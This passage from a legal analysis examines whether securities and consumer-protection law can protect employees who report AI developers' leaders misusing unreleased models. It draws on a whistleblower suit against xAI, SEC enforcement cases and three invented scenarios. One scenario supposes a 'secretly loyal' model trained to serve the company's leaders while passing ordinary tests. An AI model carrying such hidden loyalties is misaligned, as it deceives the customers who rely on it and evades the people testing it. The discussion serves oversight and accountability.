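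None of this matters if the law does not protect her report, which was the problem Baig faced in his suit against Meta.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

In June 2026, the month SpaceX listed, former xAI engineer Devin Kim sued in California state court over his dismissal in September 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly told supervisors xAI was failing to prioritize safety as it developed Grok. He says the company fired him shortly before he was due to present on the subject to its leaders.

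Kim's suit names both xAI and SpaceX, according to eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026). He warned, among other things, that Grok could spread discrimination or information related to weapons. Months after he left, people around the world used Grok to make images that undressed real people without their consent, causing what The Star's *Former xAI staffer says he was fired for questioning Grok safety* (2026) describes as a global uproar. These images make his general concern about safety look reasonable, but they do not show why xAI dismissed him.

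His dismissal in September 2025 came too early for some whistleblower laws to protect him. xAI was then a private company that SpaceX had not yet bought, so Sarbanes-Oxley did not ordinarily protect complaints to his supervisors. SpaceX's listing nine months later did not change that, and the law's 180-day filing deadline would have passed by the end of March 2026 in any case. California's SB 53 did not take effect until January 1, 2026.

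Press accounts say Kim warned his supervisors but mention no report to the SEC, which he would have needed for protection under Dodd-Frank. California's Labor Code protects employees, including those at private companies, who report a suspected violation of law to a supervisor. A worker generally has three years to sue under it, so Kim could still go to court in June 2026. But he must have reasonably believed that xAI was breaking the law, and a complaint that a company gives safety too little priority may not be specific enough.

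An xAI engineer who gave the same warnings in December 2026 would work for a subsidiary of a listed company. If she said only that Grok could help someone build a weapon, Sarbanes-Oxley would probably still not protect her. She would have a much better claim if she told her supervisor that SpaceX had described a safeguard to investors, that xAI's tests showed it did not exist, and that she believed this was securities fraud.

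## Can this law reach misuse by a company's leaders?

When the SEC receives a tip about misuse by a company's leaders, it can look for two kinds of violation. The leaders may have deceived investors about the misuse. If the company is listed, they may also have broken rules on records, controls or personal dealings, some of which apply even when nobody has lied.

### What the SEC has to prove

To win a case under Rule 10b-5, the SEC must prove a false or misleading statement or a deceptive scheme. It must also prove that the deception was material, that it was connected with buying or selling securities, and that the defendant intended to deceive or, in most courts, was extremely reckless (scienter). If the SEC can prove only carelessness, it can still use parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers offers and sales of securities.

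Investor fraud requires deception, so much bad behaviour falls outside it. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), minority shareholders complained that a majority owner had forced them out of a lumber company at $150 a share, though they valued the shares at $772. The Supreme Court held that this did not violate Rule 10b-5 because the owner had not deceived them, and it left unfair treatment of shareholders to state law. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who openly uses a model for his own purposes may breach his duties to the company without committing investor fraud.

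Scienter may be easier to prove than in most fraud cases, since a leader who orders the misuse knows about it, though the lawyers who write the company's public statements may not. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that investors could attribute a chief executive's knowledge to his company, ChinaCast, even though he had allegedly been looting it. An AI developer might therefore still be liable even if its chief executive hid the misuse from his colleagues.

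Materiality is harder to establish. When an event may or may not happen, courts consider both its probability and its size, as the Supreme Court explained in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Suppose an executive secretly uses $10 million of computing capacity, and this creates a 1% chance of a scandal that would cut the value of a $1.1 trillion company by 30%. The expected loss is $3.3 billion, or 330 times the cost of the computing. These numbers are invented, and a defendant would dispute the 1%, but the example shows why an abuse that costs a company relatively little can still matter to investors. SEC staff also wrote in 1999 that a small misstatement in a company's accounts may be material if it conceals an unlawful transaction or increases management's pay.

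### Silence, half-truths and warnings

A company can often keep quiet about misconduct without committing fraud. Macquarie Infrastructure owned terminals that stored a high-sulfur fuel oil, but it did not discuss a coming international limit on sulfur in ships' fuel. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its shares fell 41%. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b), which governs statements, prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor illustrated a half-truth with a child who tells his parents he had dessert when he ate a whole cake.

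After the decision, Section 11 of the Securities Act still imposes liability for a registration statement that omits a required fact, and the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure rules. The Court also did not decide whether the parts of Rule 10b-5 that cover deceptive schemes can apply to silence. Even so, a chief executive has a good defence to a fraud charge if neither he nor his company has ever told investors anything about who uses its unreleased models.

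Broad promises of good conduct rarely make that silence a half-truth. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after an investigation found that he had violated the company's standards of business conduct. Investors argued that HP had misled them by promoting those standards while he was breaking them. The Ninth Circuit rejected their suit in 2017, reasoning that an ethics code is a statement of aspirations, not a guarantee that everyone follows it. A court might treat an AI developer's usage policy the same way.

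Investors who sued Goldman Sachs had a similar difficulty. They accused the bank of misrepresenting that it was free of conflicts of interest or able to combat them, as Justia's *Arkansas Teacher Retirement System v. Goldman Sachs Group, Inc* (2021) explains. The Supreme Court held in June 2021 that how generic a statement is is often important evidence of whether it affected the share price. SCOTUSblog's *Goldman Sachs Group Inc. v. Arkansas Teacher Retirement System* (2021) adds that the defendant must prove there was no effect. The ruling concerned whether investors could sue as a group, which the SEC never needs to do. But the SEC must still prove that a statement was material, which is hard when the statement is as generic as "we take safety seriously".

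A specific statement about access is much better evidence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, alleging that they had hidden security weaknesses before a Russian intelligence operation compromised the company's main product. Judge Paul Engelmayer threw out most of the case but kept the claim over a "Security Statement" on the company's website (Downes, Friedlander and colleagues, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*). SolarWinds claimed there that it strictly limited employees' access, but the SEC alleged that it gave them access to the whole network on a "largely indiscriminate basis". Engelmayer did not accept that the statement was meant only for customers, though he dismissed vaguer claims in blog posts and podcasts as puffery.

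This ruling may be the most useful of these to an employee who has found misuse by a company's leaders. If a developer publishes a rule that two people must approve any use of an unreleased model, and its chief executive uses one without that approval, the employee can point to a specific public sentence and a log that contradicts it.

A company can also mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. Facebook's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data, although Facebook already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a majority of a Ninth Circuit panel held that this could mislead investors even if Facebook did not yet know that the misuse would hurt its business. A dissenting judge read the warning as being about future harm to the business. The Supreme Court heard an appeal but dismissed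 it in November 2024 without deciding it, so the ruling still applies in San Francisco, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. The SEC had already used the same theory to obtain $100 million from Facebook in 2019.

Downes and colleagues note that Engelmayer called this a "narrow circumstance", and he refused to judge SolarWinds by what it learned later about two early incidents. A leader who had ordered the misuse himself could not claim that he only learned of it later. He would face legal risk if the company had warned investors about the same kind of misuse as only a possibility.

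### Is everything securities fraud?

Matt Levine, a financial columnist at Bloomberg, has a running joke that everything is securities fraud. A company does something bad, the news comes out, its shares fall, and shareholders sue because the company didn't tell them earlier. Levine has applied the phrase to climate change, sexual harassment by executives, data breaches and the mistreatment of killer whales. The joke is also a complaint that almost any scandal at a listed company can be described as securities fraud.

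Legal scholars differ on how serious the problem is. Donald Langevoort's *Disasters and Disclosures* (2019) examines the fraud claims that follow corporate catastrophes. He takes seriously both investors' interest in what managers say about such risks beforehand and the danger of judging those statements in hindsight. Emily Strauss's *Is Everything Securities Fraud?* (2022) studies suits in which the most direct victims of the misconduct were not shareholders. Judges dismissed these suits less often than other securities suits, and the settlements were larger.

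James Park's *The Valuation Treadmill* (2022) connects much of the fraud at listed companies to the pressure to meet investors' expectations of future earnings. If the main purpose of securities law is to protect the information behind those expectations, a chief executive's secret political project has little to do with that purpose.

The case for using the law more widely is mostly practical. Shareholders lose money when leaders hide serious misconduct, and the SEC may be able to act where no other agency has both the power and the interest. The threat of a lawsuit may also make executives more careful about what they claim.

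The objections are strong too. A company's current shareholders pay for its penalty, though they may have known nothing about the misconduct, and the money rarely reaches the people who were hurt. The size of the penalty may depend more on the share price than on the harm. Developers also have a perverse incentive not to publish detailed rules on access to their models, because doing so creates evidence against them. The critics seem right that this is a poor way to regulate misconduct, but it may still be worth trying for an employee with no better statute to use.

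### Two chief executives who hid their conduct

The SEC's case against Vince McMahon shows how the agency can reach a leader's private misconduct through a company's accounts. McMahon was the founder, controlling shareholder and chief executive of World Wrestling Entertainment (WWE), as Cooley PubCo (2025) notes. In 2019 and 2022, he signed agreements for himself and the company to pay two women a total of $10.5 million. One agreed not to disclose her relationship with him, and the other agreed not to disclose her allegations against him. He did not tell WWE's board, lawyers, accountants or auditor about the agreements.

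The SEC charged McMahon over accounting and disclosure failures. According to the SEC's *Vince McMahon, Former CEO of WWE, Charged for Failure to Disclose* (2025), WWE had not recorded the payments, so it overstated its net income by about 8% in 2018 and 1.7% in 2021. WWE also should have disclosed the agreements as related-party transactions. McMahon had signed letters to the auditor that did not mention them. Without admitting the findings, he agreed to pay a $400,000 penalty and reimburse WWE about $1.3 million.

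The case against Steve Easterbrook depended on what McDonald's told investors about his departure. The company dismissed him as chief executive in November 2019 over a relationship with an employee, but treated the dismissal as without cause, which let him keep valuable shares. His separation agreement was worth more than $40 million. McDonald's later discovered undisclosed relationships with other employees. SEC (2023) found that he knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that hiding them would influence what the company told investors about his departure and pay. He accepted a $400,000 penalty and a five-year ban on serving as an officer or director, also without admitting the findings.

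An AI executive could end up in Easterbrook's position if he lied to his board's investigators about how he had used a model and the company then gave investors a misleading account of why he left. But McMahon gave the SEC conduct it could act on by signing contracts worth millions of dollars, and Easterbrook did so by concealing facts during an internal investigation. A chief executive who quietly types instructions into a model his company already owns may do neither.

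### Rules that require no lie to investors

In February 2023 the video game company Activision Blizzard agreed to pay $35 million to settle with the SEC, which had not accused it of misleading anyone. The company had told investors that it might struggle to attract and keep skilled staff. But according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023), it had no adequate system for collecting complaints about workplace misconduct from its business units, so management could not tell whether there was a problem investors should know about. The settlement also covered exit agreements that violated Rule 21F-17. If a whistleblower's tip had led to the case, the award could have been between $3.5 million and $10.5 million.

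This approach would suit an employee of a listed AI developer if the company warns investors about misuse of its models but has no way for reports about its own executives to reach the people who write its filings. The employee would not have to find a false statement in those filings.

Peirce (2023), in *The SEC Levels Up*, dissented from the Activision settlement and wrote of the alleged harassment that "it is not our concern". She argued that disclosure controls have to capture information that a company must disclose, but the SEC was demanding anything that might be relevant to deciding what to disclose. She thought that, on the SEC's logic, a company might have to report changes in workplace amenities to its disclosure committee. She also asked how the missing complaints could have mattered if the SEC did not think the company's disclosures were misleading. Her reading of the rule's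 wording is persuasive, and no court approved the majority's reading before Activision settled.

Engelmayer's SolarWinds ruling is another obstacle. He held that two misclassified security incidents did not show that the company's disclosure controls were deficient, because mistakes can happen in a sound system. A court might also see a single abuse by a chief executive as an isolated failure. An instruction to leave the executive's activity out of security reports would be better evidence of deficient controls, because it would be a flaw in the system's design.

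The law on internal accounting controls looks promising at first because a frontier model is one of a developer's most valuable assets. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a listed company to have controls that provide reasonable assurance that people have access to its assets only with management's authorization. The SEC applied the provision to companies whose computers were hacked, and the printing and marketing company R.R. Donnelley paid about $2.1 million in June 2024 to settle one such case. Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024) points out that no federal court had evaluated the theory before SolarWinds.

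Engelmayer rejected it a month later. He held that the provision covers financial accounting, such as recording and reconciling transactions, and not everything a company does to protect its property. Otherwise, he wrote, the SEC could regulate the padlocks on storage sheds and the safety measures at water parks. An access log for an AI model looks much more like a security measure than an accounting record.

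The SEC dropped the case on November 20, 2025, so it will not be able to appeal Engelmayer's ruling. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SolarWinds Dismissed* (2025) reports that the only settlement term the agency obtained was a waiver of claims against the government. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) cautions that the decision to dismiss does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Another judge could still disagree with Engelmayer, but the agency's current leaders seem unlikely to seek a contrary ruling.

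Even on the SEC's broader reading, if the chief executive approves a job on the company's servers, the company's lawyers can argue that it had "management's authorization." McMahon's case suggests an answer to that argument. He was WWE's chief executive and controlled its votes, but the SEC still found that he had circumvented WWE's accounting controls by hiding the agreements from the people who should have reviewed them. An AI company employee would have a stronger complaint if the board or a written policy required someone else's approval and the chief executive had avoided asking for it.

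The SEC's 2016 settlement with United Airlines comes closer to political misuse. United's chief executive had approved a money-losing route to South Carolina that was convenient for the chairman of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, whose support the airline wanted for a project at Newark airport. United paid $2.4 million. Downes and colleagues cite the case as an example of the SEC stretching the accounting provision. After SolarWinds, a company in United's position would have more reason to contest the charge.

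The SEC has a stronger case under a related provision, which requires a listed company to keep books that accurately reflect its transactions in reasonable detail. The SEC does not have to show that the company lied to investors or that the sum was material. If the finance department records the cost of an executive's private project as research, the entry may be a violation. But an engineer who can see the project's computing job may not have access to the ledger.

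The rules on executive perks and related parties cover self-dealing more directly. A personal benefit generally counts as a perk unless it is integrally and directly related to the executive's job. Dow Chemical paid $1.75 million in 2018 after the SEC found that it had failed to disclose about $3 million in perks its chief executive had received. An executive's free use of a powerful model for a private business would fit this category well. But these rules only require disclosure, so a company that properly reports the arrangement has complied with them.

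Insider trading law forbids the conduct itself. It covers people who trade on important non-public information in breach of a duty to its source, even if they trade the shares of an unrelated company. A model's prediction may count as such information even if the model used only public sources. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* columnist had helped others trade on his upcoming columns, which contained no secrets from the companies he wrote about. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld his convictions for mail and wire fraud because the columns' contents were the newspaper's confidential property. The justices split evenly on the securities charges, which left those convictions in place too.

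### The SEC's inquiry into OpenAI

The SEC has investigated whether OpenAI, a private company, misled its investors during a dispute over its leader's honesty. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it, according to BusinessLIVE (2024). He returned within days. Bloomberg Government's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) reports that the SEC subpoenaed the company in December, asked senior officials to preserve documents and studied Altman's internal communications.

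Misleading directors is different from misleading investors, so to bring a fraud case the SEC would have needed to connect any lack of candour with a purchase or sale of OpenAI's securities. In March 2024 OpenAI said an outside law firm had found that the board did not act out of concern about the company's statements to investors. OpenAI's board had commissioned that review, so its finding carries less weight than one by the SEC would.

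No charges from the inquiry had become public by December 2026, though it may still be open.

### The three invented cases

The table gives the most promising violation in each case. The sanctions are estimates based on earlier settlements and the agencies' powers.

| Case | Developer | Best violation | Evidence needed | Likely sanction | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: secret influence campaign | Private | Half-truth to investors about controls on models | Investor document, access log, executive's order, date of share sale | Modest penalty | There may be no such statement |
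| A | Listed | The same, or a warning that treats misuse as hypothetical | Published statement, earlier log and order | Penalty, perhaps a ban as officer or director | Showing that investors would care |
| B: secretly loyal model | Private | Deception of customers under the FTC Act | Training records, revealing tests, sales claims | FTC order, perhaps deletion of the model | Proving that the loyalty exists |
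| B | Listed | Investor fraud as well as deception of customers | The same, plus statements to investors | FTC order, large penalty, investors' lawsuits | Proving that leaders ordered it |
| C: diverted computing and trading | Private | Insider trading | Model output, company policy, trading records | Repayment of profits, further penalty, possible prosecution | Linking an output to a trade |
| C | Listed | Undisclosed personal dealing and insider trading | The same, plus computing costs and ownership of the venture | The same, plus a ban | Showing that nobody properly approved it |

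The SEC has the weakest grounds for action in Case A. A private developer may have told its investors nothing about who can use its models, and most fraud claims would then fail under *Macquarie*. A listed developer will have published more, but it can argue that one influence campaign had no effect on its business. The SEC might answer that customers and governments would stop trusting a company whose chief executive secretly tried to sway voters. That is plausible, but the SEC would have to prove that the lost trust was significant for a company that may be worth a trillion dollars.

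The FTC's case would not be much stronger, because voters who see political propaganda are not buying anything from the developer and the First Amendment strongly protects political speech. The agency would have a better case if the campaign had used customers' conversations to choose its targets, in breach of a privacy promise. If the chief executive coordinated with a candidate, the free computing capacity might also be an illegal corporate contribution, which the Federal Election Commission or prosecutors would handle.

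In Case B the FTC could act whether or not the company was publicly traded. Most customers would assume that the model they pay for serves their interests, and almost any description of the product would be misleading if the model secretly favoured the developer's leaders. To prove that the practice was unfair as well as deceptive, the FTC would have to show a likely injury, such as harm from business advice that steered customers towards the leaders' own investments.

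Materiality is also much less of a problem in Case B, because the defect is in the product itself. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that more than 1,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $1 million over 12 months. If a developer with customers like these were selling a disloyal model, a reasonable investor would want to know before the customers found out and left. Investors could also sue under section 11 if they could trace their shares to the registration statement.

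The technical evidence might be hard to get. A model that favours the company's leaders only in rare situations could pass every ordinary test, and an employee may notice a strange training run without being able to show what the model learned from it. She would want the training data, the written instruction for the run, or a test that reliably brings out the behaviour. If she had none of these, the company could explain the behaviour as an accident of training, a risk that developers already warn investors about.

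Case C would probably alarm the public the least of the three, but it gives the SEC the most grounds to act. The trading can be illegal even if the leaders work for a private developer, because they could be trading the shares of listed companies. Courts can order people who trade on inside information to give up their profits and pay a penalty of up to three times those profits. But the leaders might claim that the board had allowed them to use the model for investing. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court explained that a person who tells the source of the information that he plans to trade on it does not deceive that source. An employee would therefore want the company's policy on personal use of its models as well as the outputs. If the model drew on customers' confidential files, the board's approval would be a much weaker defence, because the customers had not agreed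 to that use.

Diverting computing capacity from a private developer could be investor fraud if its leaders had raised the money by promising to spend it on the company's own research. A broadly worded promise would make this harder to prove. International Business Times Australia reports that Anthropic told buyers of its shares it would use the proceeds "for general corporate purposes". At a listed developer, the related-party disclosure rule avoids some of the argument about materiality because its threshold doesn't depend on the company's size. The FTC would have little interest in either half of Case C unless customers were affected.

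### What a tip can start

An employee can go to the SEC without first proving any of these arguments. The law protects her if she reasonably believes she is reporting a possible violation, and SEC staff can open an investigation with much less evidence than they need for a charge. They can subpoena emails, access logs and testimony that she could not safely collect herself. Lying to them is a crime, and destroying records to obstruct them can bring up to 20 years in prison. They can also send what they find to the Justice Department, which can prosecute computer intrusion, wire fraud and other offences that the SEC does not handle.

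The best argument for taking leadership misuse to the SEC, and a good one, is that a tip could expose the misuse even if the agency never brings a fraud case. In Case A, a request to preserve documents, like the one OpenAI officials reportedly received, could stop the chief executive from quietly deleting the logs of his campaign. It could also alert colleagues and directors who knew nothing about the campaign.

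But her information must have a plausible relationship to some securities violation, as the SEC said when it adopted its whistleblower rules in 2011. An honest belief that the chief executive is dangerous is not enough. An employee who has found the influence campaign but has never seen a statement to investors about controls on the models may not be able to show this relationship. Before she submits the form, she should look for such a statement on the company's website, in its published safety policies and, if the company is listed, in its filings.

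SEC staff can also decline to pursue her tip, and they work slowly when they do pursue one. WWE's board learned of McMahon's agreements in April 2022, according to Morrison Foerster (2025), and the SEC settled with him 33 months later. The agency charged Easterbrook 38 months after McDonald's dismissed him. Such delays matter more when an executive is still misusing a model than when the misconduct has already ended.

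### What the leaders could keep

If the SEC won Case A, it could obtain a penalty and an order not to violate the securities laws again. Neither would stop the chief executive from using the model. The company could correct the false statement by telling investors that he may use unreleased models without anyone's approval, and then let him continue. The SEC can negotiate stronger conditions, such as an independent consultant to review the company's controls, but it has to connect them to the securities violation.

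A ban on serving as an officer or director is more serious, but it applies only to companies that file public reports with the SEC. A banned executive could still run a private developer, and he would keep his shares and votes. After Elon Musk claimed in 2018 that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, he and the company each paid $20 million to settle with the SEC. Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least three years but remained chief executive throughout. He now runs SpaceX and, through it, xAI.

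McMahon's career shows how much voting control can matter. He resigned as WWE's chief executive in June 2022, after the board learned of the agreements. In January 2023 he used his controlling vote to return to the board and became executive chairman. He left WWE's parent company a year later, after a former employee filed a lawsuit against him, as Chapman reports in *Former WWE CEO Vince McMahon reaches deal with SEC* (2025). The SEC's order came a year after he left and did not ban him from anything.

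At Anthropic, a ban on one founder would leave the other six in control of the founders' voting share. International Business Times Australia reports that this share starts to expire only if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 consecutive days, and that a 450-day transition then follows. thezvi expects the founders to run the company indefinitely. But the board could dismiss a chief executive for misusing a model, and it would not first have to prove that he had deceived an investor.

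The FTC's remedies fit Case B better. An FTC order could forbid the company to sell the disloyal model or require the company to delete it, which would remove the danger to customers. But the order would not remove the leaders who directed the training, and they would still have the staff and computing capacity to train another disloyal model.
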